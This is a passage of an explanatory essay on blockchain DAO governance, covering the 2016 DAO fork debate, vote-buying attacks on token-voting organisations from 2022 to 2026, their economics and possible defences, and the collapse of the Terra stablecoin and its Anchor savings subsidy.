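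The opposite view is that people write code for a purpose that its users understand well enough. A customer who finds a cash machine that fails to debit the account doesn't become the owner of whatever it pays out. DuPont remarks that anyone with legal training will find the letter "galling and borderline humorous", since it is based on the assumptions that intent doesn't matter and that terms of service outrank the courts. The missing specification also matters less than it first seems, because step 3 of the program reduces a member's balance after payment. That step makes no sense unless the member is to be paid only once, so anyone able to find the flaw could also have recognized it as a flaw.

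The cash machine is an imperfect comparison because the DAO's investors had more or less accepted that the software was their whole agreement, which no bank tells its customers about its machines. But even if the terms gave the attacker a good claim against the other investors, they bound only people who had joined the fund. Miners who had never bought a token had not promised to keep running the old software.

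Supporters of the old chain replied that Ethereum had made a promise too. The Ethereum Classic (2016) declaration of independence recalls that Ethereum had advertised programs that would "run exactly as programmed", and had said that nobody would be able to cheat, censor or meddle. The theft showed that these aims can conflict. The program had run exactly as written, but an outsider had used it to take other people's money, and only interference could get the money back. The declaration put non-interference first. It argued that if a crowd could decide that one holder's ether was tainted, then one ether was no longer as good as another and no entry in the ledger was final.

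*Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (Arvicco, 2016) makes the best argument against the fork, and does so without defending the attacker. It compares the finality of a blockchain to gravity. If someone pushes a piano out of a window and it kills a passer-by, nobody can complain that the piano fell, but the person who pushed it still goes to prison. On this view, "code is law" describes how the ledger behaves and leaves theft to the courts. Arvicco then asks who would judge the next case if a blockchain's users handed out justice themselves. Would they shut down a market in forged identity cards, and how could its owner appeal? Making a single exception would be worse than setting up a system for such cases, because every later victim could ask why The DAO's investors deserved a rescue and others didn't.

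Nobody in 2016 had a good answer to Arvicco's questions about procedure, but his alternative also had a gap. A court could have convicted the thief, if anyone had found him, but it could not have moved the ether, since no bank or company could return it. Exchanges offered some protection, because a thief who wanted dollars had to use one. By November 2017 the attacker had still not touched about 3.4 million of the old chain's coins, then worth $58 million. This is some evidence that stolen coins are hard to spend, but that difficulty would not have repaid the people who lost them.

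### Who decided

Wilcke wrote for the Foundation that neither it nor "any other single entity" could make the decision. In the same post, he announced that an informal online poll called carbonvote would determine the default setting of Geth, the Foundation's version of the Ethereum software. Owners voted from the accounts where they kept their ether, and each ether counted as one vote, so a person with 10,000 ether outweighed 9,000 people with one each. Over 85% of the votes were for the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022).

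The 85% is a share of the votes cast, and ether owners had only about a day to vote. The poll was announced on 15 July and closed at block 1,894,000, when the network was adding roughly one block every 14 seconds. Ethereum Classic's declaration objects that the developers had earlier called the poll "unofficial", and it dismisses the result as unrepresentative. The poll, which weighted votes by ether, also allowed people who held DAO tokens to vote on their own refund.

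In July, the new version of Geth joined the fork by default, and opponents had to use a special command to opt out. The developers had to pick some default, but this one meant that inertia now favoured intervention, whereas in June a miner who took no action had counted against the freeze.

Afterwards the Foundation committed its staff and money to the new chain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) presented this as support for a consensus that the poll and the adoption of the new software had revealed. DuPont writes instead that the decision had the "political clout" of Buterin and the Foundation behind it. Both descriptions fit the record. No one could force a miner to run the new software, and a fork that most users hated would probably have failed. Yet a few dozen people wrote the options, set the timetable and chose the default, and several of them had been curators of the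 fund they were rescuing. Their power came from other users' trust and their own ability to write the code, not from any office they held.

Those who lost the vote could keep the old ledger. Anyone who owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains, and could sell one and hold the other. Few outvoted minorities get such a remedy, so the fork seems to me easier to defend than a reversal by a bank or a ministry would be. But the separation was messy, because the two ledgers shared accounts and keys, and someone could copy a payment made on one and repeat it on the other. The Ethereum Classic project blames the Foundation for releasing the fork without protection against this, at the expense of exchanges and thousands of users.

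The split also left the rescuers holding about 8.1 million coins on the old chain, which The DAO's investors had not expected to exist. On 10 August, a successor to the Robin Hood Group and the Swiss exchange Bity tried to convert about 3 million of them into other currencies without announcing it. Other exchanges froze most of the coins. Two days later the group said it would give token holders the coins themselves, and most holders eventually collected them. BitMEX names only two publicly known members of this group, so investors who had bought into a fund without managers were depending on people they mostly could not identify to return their money.

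Ethereum's users no longer seem to want such rescues. The Defiant reported that in a poll about three years later, 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said such intervention was never acceptable, however much ether was at stake. However, a poll about a hypothetical theft is weak evidence of what people would do about a real one. Ethereum Classic also still has defenders. In *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*, Burns (2025) calls the refusal to fork "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth".

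### The regulator and the leftover ether

The SEC published its report in July 2017, a year after the fork, and brought no charges. It concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, like shares in a company, so American law had required the sellers to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. Part of the legal test is whether buyers expect to profit from other people's managerial work. The SEC found that they did, even though investors could vote, because the votes gave them little real control. The curators screened the proposals, and the holders were scattered and mostly anonymous to one another. The SEC added that automating some functions with smart contracts does not take conduct outside the securities laws.

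By November 2017, token holders on the new chain had collected about 97% of the ether. Most of the rest was in the main withdrawal contract, but 76,204 ether sat in a separate account for awkward cases. Some of it came from late buyers, who had paid more than the standard price. BitMEX warned that the people who controlled the withdrawal contracts could empty them at any time through built-in "safety hatches".

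According to Gitcoin, six volunteer curators informally looked after the keys to about 75,000 unclaimed ether for nearly a decade. They left the money alone while its value rose enormously. In early 2026 the curators, led by Griff Green, a former Slock.it employee who had helped to organise the 2016 rescue, announced that they would use it to fund work on Ethereum's security. DL News put its value then at more than $220 million, more than the whole fund had raised. By mid-February a fall in the price of ether had reduced this to about $150 million (Cryptonewz, 2026).

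The plan is to stake some of the ether, locking it up to help run the network in return for a yield, and to spend the yield on grants. "It's 2026 and we never touched any of those funds," Green said in a statement quoted by Unchained. Some of the money will remain available to original investors who come forward. Buterin is again one of the curators. Their authority over the leftover ether comes from Wilcke's specification of July 2016, which allowed the curator to withdraw whatever the refund formula did not cover and distribute it "as appropriate".

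## Buying control of token-voting organisations, 2022 to 2026

The 2016 thief exploited a flaw in The DAO's code, but many later attackers have needed only votes. Votes in a DAO come with governance tokens, which anyone can usually buy. In a governance attack, someone uses purchases, loans, bribes or deception to get enough votes to pass a proposal that takes the DAO's assets. The program then carries out the proposal as it would after an honest vote.

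### From proposal to payment

DAOs count tokens instead of people because a blockchain records only accounts. One person can open a thousand accounts, so a rule of one vote per account would favour whoever opened the most. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, describe a procedure that most of them share:

1. Someone who holds more than a minimum number of tokens submits a proposal, along with the code that will run if it passes.
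2. After a waiting period, the program takes a snapshot of how many tokens each account holds. Tokens bought after the snapshot carry no vote on that proposal.
3. Holders vote for a set period. In many DAOs they can vote only if they assigned their tokens to a delegate before the snapshot, though they may name themselves.
4. The proposal passes if a majority favours it and enough tokens have voted to reach a minimum, the quorum.
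5. In many DAOs a timelock follows, a compulsory delay between the passing of a proposal and its execution.
6. The program runs the code. Some DAOs leave this step to a trusted person, but in others it happens automatically.

At Uniswap, a large token exchange on Ethereum, the wait before the snapshot lasts about two days, the voting nearly six and the timelock two more. Several other DAOs wait only one block before the snapshot, which on Ethereum is about twelve seconds. In those DAOs, a holder who has not already named a delegate learns of a hostile proposal too late to vote against it.

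Few token holders vote. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in March 2024, holders used an average of 5% of all tokens in recent votes. If other holders' turnout stayed at that level, an attacker with just over 5% of the tokens could outvote them all combined.

### When an attack pays

Suppose a successful proposal can reach assets worth *V*. The attacker buys the necessary tokens for *C*, resells them afterwards for *R* and pays *F* in fees. The attack pays if

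*V* > (*C* − *R*) + *F*

A robbery usually ruins the price of the victim's token, so a cautious DAO should assume that *R* is low but not that it is zero. Once the snapshot has fixed the votes, an attacker can vote and start selling before the public has understood the proposal. For the same reason *V* should leave out the DAO's holdings of its own token, which the robbery would devalue. The attacker can also avoid buying altogether:

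| Route to the votes | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|
| Buying tokens | The loss on resale, plus trading fees |
| Borrowing tokens against collateral | Interest, while the lender bears any fall in the token's price |
| Borrowing tokens for a single transaction | One small fee |
| Renting votes or bribing voters | The rent or the bribe |

Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, is an extreme case. Faridi (2026) reports in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* that on 23 August 2026 an attacker took about 2,843 ether, then worth $6.9 million, and $1.68 million in digital dollars from its vaults. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts the cost of the votes at about $951 and attributes the loss to the voting system, not a bug. With *V* at $8.5 million and *C* at $951, the resale price hardly matters,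 because even if the votes could not be resold, an attacker who expected to succeed once in 8,900 attempts would have broken even, ignoring fees.

Votes can be this cheap because their price need not depend on the value of what they control. A company's share price has some connection to its assets because shareholders own whatever remains after its debts, but the money in a lending service's vaults belongs to depositors. If holders of the governance token expect to earn almost nothing from it, the token will trade for almost nothing, however much the depositors put in.

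An attack can be profitable only if the inequality holds, but the attacker must also be able to get the tokens. At Ampleforth, another DAO in the 2024 survey, the treasury was worth about five times as much as all the delegated votes, even excluding the DAO's own tokens. Yet the tokens for sale on Uniswap amounted to less than 9% of those votes, so an outsider would have struggled to buy a majority there. But four accounts each already held more tokens than everyone had delegated, so any of their owners could have taken a majority without buying anything.

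### Four attacks before 2026

On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan to buy control of Beanstalk, which issued a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. A flash loan requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, or the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain two-thirds of the votes, and invoked an emergency procedure that let such a majority execute a proposal immediately. The proposal, which claimed to donate money to Ukraine, emptied Beanstalk's fund, and the attacker repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

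A snapshot taken one block earlier would have prevented this attack, since nobody can hold a flash loan from one block to the next. The danger was already known. The longer version of *SoK* (2024) describes how a company called BProtocol used a flash loan in October 2020 to speed its own proposal through a vote at MakerDAO, which then added safeguards.

In February 2022, an attacker took control of Build Finance by winning an ordinary majority vote. On the 9th, the attacker proposed giving themselves the power to create new BUILD tokens, the DAO's own currency. Members raised the alarm in a chat channel and voted the proposal down. The attacker moved their tokens to a different account and tried again the next day. This time nobody noticed, and the proposal passed. The attacker then created BUILD tokens and traded them for everything of value in the liquidity pools, which are shared pots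 of tokens that let people swap one kind for another. The trades brought in about $470,000. The members who defeated the first proposal might well have defeated the second if they had known about it.

Interest in Indexed Finance, a portfolio service, faded after a hack in 2021. By November 2023 it had nearly ceased to exist, but its timelock contract still held various tokens. On 16 November, within about ten hours, an attacker bought its governance tokens, proposed to take over the contract, voted and sold the tokens. One of the founders appealed for votes, and the holders narrowly defeated the proposal. Anyone could have cancelled it, because the attacker no longer held enough tokens to make a proposal, but nobody did.

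Expecting a second attempt, the remaining members proposed to hand the contract to a program that nobody controlled, which would have put the tokens permanently beyond everyone's reach. A day later another attacker arrived with more votes than the first. The snapshot of voting power for the members' proposal had already been taken, so the new votes could not affect it, and it would execute first. Both sides stood to lose everything. They negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker gave up in return for about $10,000. The vote saved the money only because the members were prepared to destroy it. The DAO then gave control to a wallet that several former contributors operate jointly.

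The fourth case is harder to classify. Compound is a large lending service whose governance token is called COMP. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader using the name Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, from the treasury into a vault the group had designed, which it said would earn a return. Earlier versions had failed, but this one, Proposal 289, passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The votes cast represented about 13% of all COMP, which is low for a decision of that size but more than double Compound's average in the 2024 survey.

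The proposal passed by 48,555 votes, a margin representing tokens worth roughly $2.3 million. Opponents called the result an attack, although the group had announced its purpose and followed the procedure. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal before it took effect. In return, Compound's side proposed paying 30% of the service's reserves each year to holders who locked up their COMP.

### Four losses in 2026

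In July 2026 BonkDAO, which manages funds for a joke currency named Bonk, lost $20 million to thieves who bought up its votes. The currency's price fell by 7%, according to Antipov (2026), *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов* ("They bought up the votes and stole $20 million"). Term lost money in the same way in August. Its developers then closed some vaults to new deposits and revoked the powers that the votes had conferred.

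The next target, in September, was Neutron, one of the linked blockchains called Cosmos. Its developers had put it into maintenance mode in June. An attacker spent $20,199 on Neutron's governance tokens and used them to pass a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover". According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), the vote ran on an expedited timetable and the attacker committed the tokens twelve minutes before it closed. Opponents had almost no time to respond, and Neutron evidently had no early snapshot to exclude the tokens. The proposal gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop, whose contracts held about $9.5 million.

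Hifi Finance, another lending service, lost control of its DAO in October. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on a blockchain researcher known as Spreek, who traced the last-minute vote to four transfers funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where tokens came from. About $1 million in collateral was moved, and the attacker later created 25 million governance tokens.

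The survey's data had shown two years earlier that Hifi was exposed. In March 2024 about 2% of its tokens were voting, three accounts each held more tokens than the total delegated, and nobody had the power to cancel a proposal. But the survey also valued Hifi's treasury at practically nothing, which would have made it look like a poor target. The attacker took borrowers' collateral instead. A DAO estimating its own *V* therefore has to count everything its votes can move, including assets it doesn't own.

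### Who stopped the losses at Neutron

Neutron's losses could have been five times as large, but someone with the power to pause the chain did so soon after the vote. The validators of Cosmos Hub, the central blockchain in Neutron's family, then stopped that chain too. Validators propose and check new blocks, and no payment goes through unless enough of them cooperate. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that validators or their backers lock up tokens as security, and the network can confiscate some of those tokens if the validators cheat. Cosmos Hub processed no payments for 24 hours and 48 minutes, even for users who had never heard of Neutron.

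Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that about $5 million of the money was stuck on Neutron and $2.2 million was in the attacker's account on Cosmos Hub, held as 1.2 million ATOM, the Hub's currency. Another $300,000 was in transit and due to come back. The remaining $1.8 million had reached Ethereum, where the validators had no power.

During the halt, the Cosmos validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM into a wallet that a group of validator companies controls jointly. White reports the amount as 1.73 million ATOM in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, but Whale Alert gives 1.23 million, which is closer to Toon's figure. As in Ethereum's 2016 fork, the network's operators reassigned tokens without the holder's signature. Ethereum's users had argued for a month before their fork, while the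 Cosmos validators needed about a day.

The validators saved most of the money, but the attacker still got $1.8 million after spending $20,199, a return of nearly ninety to one. A late halt would have made the attack unprofitable only if it had blocked almost all of the theft, so halts limit damage better than they deter further attacks.

Outsiders also intervened in a smaller case that August. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) relays an account from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange whose monitoring systems had spotted a proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The DAO had set a low threshold for submitting proposals. A private company's security department, which the token holders had not elected, saved the treasury.

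### What audits look for

DAOs commonly pay outside firms to audit their code. To see whether these audits address the real dangers, Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents and sorted them into four overlapping classes.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token control | 14 | The attacker buys or borrows a majority |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | The attacker disguises a proposal or buries it among others |
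| Code and protocol flaws | 9 | The attacker finds a bug, as at The DAO |
| Bribery | 4 | The attacker pays holders to support a proposal |

Almost all the serious problems that auditors had reported were in the code class. Finding such problems is useful. One audit in 2023 found that certain proposals could pass with more votes against than for, because the program checked only whether the votes in favour had reached the quorum. But checking that a program counts votes correctly does not show how much it would cost to buy a majority. Term's program could have passed that kind of audit and still allowed a buyer to take control of $8.5 million for the price of a cheap laptop.

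The survey's numbers are rough. The researchers found incidents by searching the web and asking experts, so they will have missed attacks that nobody publicised. A few entries were accidents or standing practices, and the sample of audits was small. But their conclusion that most incidents worked through people and money does not depend on exact counts, and the 2026 attacks fit it.

Two cases from the human-computer class show why voters cannot protect themselves simply by reading proposals. In May 2023 an attacker copied a proposal that Tornado Cash's voters had already accepted, and added an instruction that let the proposal's program destroy itself. After the voters approved the copy, the attacker used that instruction to destroy the program and put different code in its place. At Synthetify, a dormant DAO, another attacker submitted more than twenty meaningless proposals over two months,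 and nobody else voted on them. The attacker then submitted one that took the DAO's assets, worth $230,000, and it passed unopposed after the usual seven days.

### Bribes, and votes sold in secret

Bribing a token holder for a vote can cost far less than buying the token. Suppose 10,000 people each hold tokens worth $100, and an attacker proposes a change that would make all the tokens worthless. If one holder's vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, selling it costs that holder ten cents on average, so it makes sense to accept a dollar. The attacker can then buy 5,001 votes for $5,001, although the tokens behind them are worth about $500,000. Each sale is sensible for the seller, but together the sellers lose nearly half a million dollars. The other holders lose about as much and receive no bribe.

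Buying votes from delegates may be even cheaper. A popular delegate can cast thousands of votes for other people but own few tokens, and so lose little when the token price collapses. A delegate who sells those votes is corrupt in the strict sense, so delegation brings corruption back into a system that was supposed to have no officials. However, most delegates have a known name or pseudonym, so they have a reputation to lose, and some could be prosecuted.

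Some vote trading is public. A service called Paladin Lending let holders deposit tokens in a pool and collect fees from people who wanted to use the votes. Renters never received the tokens, and the blockchain recorded each deal, so other holders could spot an attack in advance. By 2024 the pools held too few tokens for anyone to take over a DAO with them alone.

In 2018 Philip Daian and three colleagues described a hidden version, which they called a Dark DAO. One way to build it is with a computer chip whose contents even its owner can't read. The seller lets a program on the chip control the key to an account. The program signs votes as the buyer directs but prevents the buyer from taking the tokens, so neither side has to trust the other. On the blockchain, the bought votes look like those of many unconnected people who happen to agree.

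Researchers have since built working prototypes, but Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no Dark DAO in use when they wrote in 2024. This is less reassuring than it would be for other attacks, because a successful Dark DAO would leave little evidence. The known governance attacks also suggest that criminals may not have needed one, because turnout was so low that they could buy enough votes openly.

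### What the defences cost

Delays are the simplest protection. A wait before the snapshot prevents voting with flash-loaned tokens and gives holders time to name delegates, and a timelock gives them time to react to a result. Synthetify's seven days did not help because nobody was watching. Delays also hold up honest decisions. A lending service may need to tighten its collateral rules within hours when prices crash. This is one reason designers add expedited procedures like those attackers used at Beanstalk and Neutron.

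A second protection is a guardian, a person or committee that can cancel proposals. Guardians have a good record against theft. In September 2021 a proposal at Venus, a lending service, promised $29 million in tokens to its supporters and initially passed, but the developers cancelled it on their own authority. In July 2022 Yam Finance's team cancelled a proposal whose text concealed an attempt to take Yam's $3.1 million treasury.

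But *SoK* also records that Yam's holders had voted a few days earlier to let people exchange tokens for their share of the treasury. Each token was trading at 11 cents, while its share was worth 25. The team responded by calling for another vote, and a binding vote approved the exchange only months later. The people who could stop a thief could also resist paying out money that the holders had asked for, and an outsider would have had trouble telling whether they were being prudent or serving themselves.

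Larger organisations elect a council instead. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can act in emergencies. After a thief took about $292 million from the KelpDAO project in April 2026, the council froze some of the funds, as Value The Markets' *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* reports. It worked with law enforcement and left the next step to Arbitrum's voters. An election gives the council a better claim to its power than Venus's developers had. But the council is still a small group that can freeze people's money, which gives others a reason to bribe, threaten or sue its members.

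Spending caps avoid this concentration of power. If no proposal may spend more than 2% of the treasury, an attacker must win many votes to drain it, which gives the other members time to notice. But the DAO also can't make a large payment quickly, even when every member wants it to. A cap also fails if the same majority can vote to remove it, and it would not have protected Build Finance, where the attacker created new tokens instead of spending existing ones.

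Other designs limit what a majority can do to a minority. Members of NounsDAO who disliked its direction left in 2023 with their share of the treasury, using a more successful version of The DAO's split. Leaving takes time, so this option helps more against a slow takeover than a sudden one. Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, added a second chamber in which each approved citizen has one vote. Buying tokens doesn't give anyone control of that chamber, but someone now has to decide who counts as a citizen.

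All of these except delays, caps and exits put named people back in charge of something. For a DAO with an active membership, a guardian who can cancel proposals but can't spend anything seems reasonable, since the worst the guardian can do alone is obstruct. An abandoned DAO has few honest decisions left to hold up, so its members could accept very long delays or shut down voting, as Indexed Finance did only after two attacks.

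### Theft or shareholder activism

Investors buy shares in badly run companies, outvote the management and sell off the assets, and most people consider this ordinary business. Someone who buys governance tokens could claim to be doing the same. DigixDAO's holders, for instance, voted to dissolve it and share out its ether, which was worth more than all of its governance tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues do not count this as an attack, because every holder received a share in proportion to their tokens, but they do count it as one when a majority keeps the money for itself.

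That is a good test, and company law uses something similar. A majority shareholder can replace the directors, but the directors owe duties to the company as a whole, and a court can stop the majority from selling the company's assets to itself for far less than they are worth. In many countries, the buyer of a large stake must also announce it. A DAO's program enforces none of these protections. Defending an attacker for merely following the rules therefore treats a DAO vote as if it were as respectable as a shareholder vote, even though it lacks the restrictions that made shareholder voting respectable.

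By this standard, Build Finance's attacker was a thief. Compound's case is harder to judge. Proposal 289 would have placed $24 million under arrangements designed by the winning side, so the losers had good reason to object. But the settlement promised payments to any holder who locked up tokens, much like a dividend won by an activist investor. Whatever its original purpose, the Golden Boys' campaign led to holders getting a share of Compound's large reserve, which they had not had before.

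Incumbents can also misuse the word "attack". In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought 30% of the tokens of Steemit, a blockchain-based publishing network. The twenty elected "witnesses" who ran it froze his tokens before he had taken anything. He fought back and eventually installed witnesses of his own. Both sides used control of the system against the other, and a single buyer ended up controlling it.

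The size of the majority hardly matters for Term, Neutron and Hifi, because the vaults, exchange pools and collateral accounts held customers' money. Many of those customers may never have owned a governance token. Even a unanimous vote would have given token holders no right to that money, just as a bank's shareholders have no right to empty its customers' accounts.

A takeover may look like an ordinary vote, as it did at Abracadabra, the project behind a stablecoin called Magic Internet Money. White recounts in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that a vote with few participants in June 2026 gave "stewardship" of the project to a group that promised to revive it. Within days, treasury wallets sold about $500,000 of the stablecoin. In July, wallets under the project's control moved about $8.3 million without explanation, some of it to an exchange. Nobody has established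 where the money went or who benefited. A later proposal to close the project, on which two wallets voted, blamed earlier hacks and did not mention the $8.3 million.

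## The collapse of the Terra stablecoin

In May 2022, holders of the stablecoin TerraUSD (UST) lost money without anyone taking control of anything. They lost far more than was stolen from Term and Neutron, where the thieves first had to win a vote. UST and its sister token, LUNA, had been worth over $50 billion together that spring. Investors lost more than $40 billion when both crashed, according to *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025).

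Most large stablecoins are issued by a company that holds a dollar, or something like a government bond, for each token, so holders have to trust the company and its bank. Do Kwon and Daniel Shin, who founded Terraform Labs in 2018, offered a stablecoin, UST, that was meant to require trust in neither. A program on Terraform's own blockchain, Terra, would keep UST at $1, backed only by another token, LUNA, and by traders seeking a profit. Terraform advertised that one UST could always be exchanged for a dollar's worth of LUNA, and Kwon said that Terra's users governed the system. Advocates of rules over discretion have long argued that central bankers will be tempted to break promises about money, and UST was supposed to remove the need for a central banker.

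### One UST for a dollar's worth of LUNA

Suppose UST slips to 98 cents. A trader buys 100,000 UST for $98,000 and hands them to the program, which destroys them and creates $100,000 worth of new LUNA. The trader sells the LUNA and makes $2,000 before fees. These purchases push up the price of UST, and the swaps reduce its supply. If UST rises to $1.02, traders swap $100,000 of LUNA for 100,000 new UST and sell those for $102,000. In calm times, there will always be traders willing to make these trades for the profit, so the price stays close to a dollar.

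When UST is below a dollar, the profit comes at the expense of existing LUNA holders, because each new LUNA token shrinks their share of the total. They could tolerate this while demand for UST was growing, because creating each new UST required somebody to give up a dollar's worth of LUNA.

The program also needed LUNA's price, which an oracle supplied from several exchanges every 30 seconds. An oracle is any source that gives a smart contract information about the outside world. *Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, explains how a trader could have abused this. In an example with invented figures, the trader sells enough LUNA to push its price from $80 to $40, then swaps a million UST for 25,000 LUNA instead of 12,500. The trader then buys LUNA until the price recovers and swaps the 25,000 LUNA for two million UST.

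To make the trick unprofitable, Terra charged a swap fee that rose once the day's volume passed a limit. A series of votes raised that limit from $400,000 a day to $293 million by February 2022. But the fee also rose when honest holders rushed to redeem, so they received less of the promised dollar's worth when they most wanted it.

### The arithmetic of a falling LUNA

The program creates $1 worth of LUNA for each UST, so it creates more LUNA when LUNA's price is lower. About 345 million LUNA existed just before the crash.

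| Price of LUNA | LUNA created for 1 UST | LUNA created for 1 billion UST | Increase on 345 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.0125 | 12.5 million | 4% |
| $8 | 0.125 | 125 million | 36% |
| $0.08 | 12.5 | 12.5 billion | 3,600% |

With Luna at $80, the market could probably absorb a billion dollars of redemptions, but at $8 the same redemptions would create ten times as many new tokens. Those tokens would lower the price, so the next redemption would create even more, in a cycle traders call a death spiral.

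A simple formula shows how much UST holders could get if they all redeemed at once. Let *M* be the total value of all LUNA and *U* the number of UST. At the current price the program creates LUNA worth *U* dollars on paper, so the former UST holders now own a fraction *U* ÷ (*M* + *U*) of all LUNA. If the total is still worth *M*, each of their UST has brought them

*M* ÷ (*M* + *U*) dollars.

If all holders redeem their UST and sell the LUNA they receive, they get 67 cents per UST when LUNA is worth twice as much as the outstanding UST, 50 cents when the two are worth the same, and 20 cents when LUNA is worth a quarter as much. Someone who redeems and sells before the others can still get nearly a dollar, so holders have a good reason to go first.

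Once *M* falls below *U*, UST holders would come up short even if they received every LUNA in existence. But Liu and colleagues note that a company's shares are worth what remains after its debts, so a company with $5 million of shares and $10 million of debt can be solvent. If buyers had priced LUNA this way, subtracting the UST that might be converted into LUNA, nothing special would have happened when *M* fell to *U*. Discussions on social media suggest that many buyers instead treated LUNA's market value as a reserve backing UST, and so had reason to panic when it looked too small.

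### A savings account at 19.5%

Few people needed UST to buy things. Most of it was deposited in Anchor, a lending service that Terraform built and opened in March 2021, which paid depositors about 19.5% a year. Comparable services on Ethereum paid 2% to 3% in early 2022. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence.

Borrowers put up other tokens as collateral and paid an annual rate of

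2% + 42% × (loans ÷ deposits).

If loans equaled a quarter of Anchor's deposits, borrowers paid 12.5% interest, which came to only about 3% of all deposits. Interest alone could have covered the 19.5% paid to depositors only if borrowers had taken about two-thirds of the deposits. Anchor also earned income from the borrowers' collateral, but from December 2021 its payments far exceeded its total income.

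A reserve made up the difference. Terraform put $71 million into it in July 2021, and a foundation linked to the company added $510 million in February 2022. Both sums came from swapping LUNA for new UST. By April the subsidy was costing $6 million a day, a rate of more than $2 billion a year.

Anchor also subsidized borrowers with its own governance token, ANC. For those who borrowed as much as their collateral allowed, the subsidy made borrowing cost less than deposits earned. They could therefore borrow UST, deposit it back into Anchor and keep the difference. Liu and colleagues found that at least 20% of loans, and often as much as 60%, were redeposited this way. The rules permitted this, and it made Anchor's public lending service look busier than it was.

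Defenders saw the yield as advertising that Terraform could stop paying for once enough people used UST for other things. Start-ups often lose money on their first customers for this reason. But most Anchor users started using it on their first day on Terra, and these newcomers did not generate enough fees elsewhere to pay for the subsidy.

Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly, an investment firm that had put a little money into Anchor, writes in *The Reign of Terra* (2022) that the guaranteed yield effectively turned Anchor into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. Liu and colleagues point out that, unlike in a typical Ponzi scheme, anyone could see the size of the subsidy on the blockchain, but they doubt that many investors understood it.

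### Who could lower the rate

Anchor was a DAO whose ANC holders voted on the interest rate. A high rate attracted deposits, which increased ANC holders' income. LUNA holders bore much of the risk that the whole system would fail, but LUNA gave them no vote at Anchor. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that decentralised governance added inefficiencies and made the instability worse.

On 23 March 2022, ANC holders finally passed a proposal to let Anchor's rate fall by at most 1.5 percentage points a month when the reserve was shrinking. The change took effect on 1 May, six days before the run began. At that pace, the rate would have taken eleven months to fall from 19.5% to 3%.

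The evidence for blaming decentralisation is weaker than the evidence for blaming the subsidy. Liu and colleagues argue from the voters' incentives but do not show that different voters would have cut the rate sooner. Terraform also wanted a high rate, and it had influence because it had kept more than 800 million of the first billion LUNA, each of which carried a vote on Terra. Terra's voters could act quickly when its founder asked them to expand the supply of UST. In November 2021 they passed two proposals from Kwon to turn 88.7 million LUNA from a community fund into UST, and within days the supply rose from 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion.

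### The run of May 2022

LUNA peaked at $119 on 5 April 2022 and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. In the second half of April, fewer people joined Anchor and more left.

Liu and colleagues collected 228 million transactions from Terra's blockchain and trading records from 19 exchanges. Two data companies, Nansen and Flipside, helped process the records and match some accounts to known firms. Liu and colleagues then removed exchanges and other intermediaries, sorted the remaining accounts by their Anchor deposits on 6 May, and followed each one through the crash.

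On 7 May two large accounts withdrew nearly 400 million UST from Anchor in stages. One sent 175 million to Ethereum around noon but did not sell at first. At 21:44 Terraform took 150 million UST out of a pool on Curve, an exchange for stablecoins, to prepare for a new pool it planned to open there the following week. The old pool still held just as many other stablecoins, so this did not make it harder to sell UST. Four minutes later, the second account withdrew its last 85 million UST from Anchor and sold them on Curve in a single trade. The first account then sold 150 million. UST fell to about 97.5 cents before Terraform's trading programs pushed it most of the way back to a dollar.

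Withdrawals continued for two days. Late on 9 May, the total value of LUNA fell to that of the outstanding UST, and UST dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May, UST was worth less than 20 cents and Anchor held under 2 billion UST.

The researchers measured each account's loss by comparing its value on 6 May with the value of what it still held on 13 May plus what it had withdrawn. For example, an account with 1,000 UST that withdrew 300 at 90 cents and kept 700 until they were worth 20 cents had $270 + $140 = $410 left, a loss of 59%.

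| Anchor deposit before the run | Average loss |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million UST | 26% |
| 1 million to 10 million UST | 32% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 UST | 60% |
| Less than 1,000 UST | 76% |

The largest depositors withdrew first and took out almost everything. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST began withdrawing nearly two days later, and the smallest kept adding money until 10 May, perhaps hoping to buy cheaply before a recovery. Depositors who had used several exchanges, or had moved tokens between blockchains, lost less than others with accounts of the same size.

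These figures are approximate because one person may own several accounts and tokens are valued at their price when they leave an account. Someone who moved UST to an exchange and failed to sell it therefore lost more than the table shows. This would understate losses among those who moved their tokens early, many of them large holders. Even so, the gap between 26% and 76% is large, and the order in which people left doesn't depend on the valuation method.

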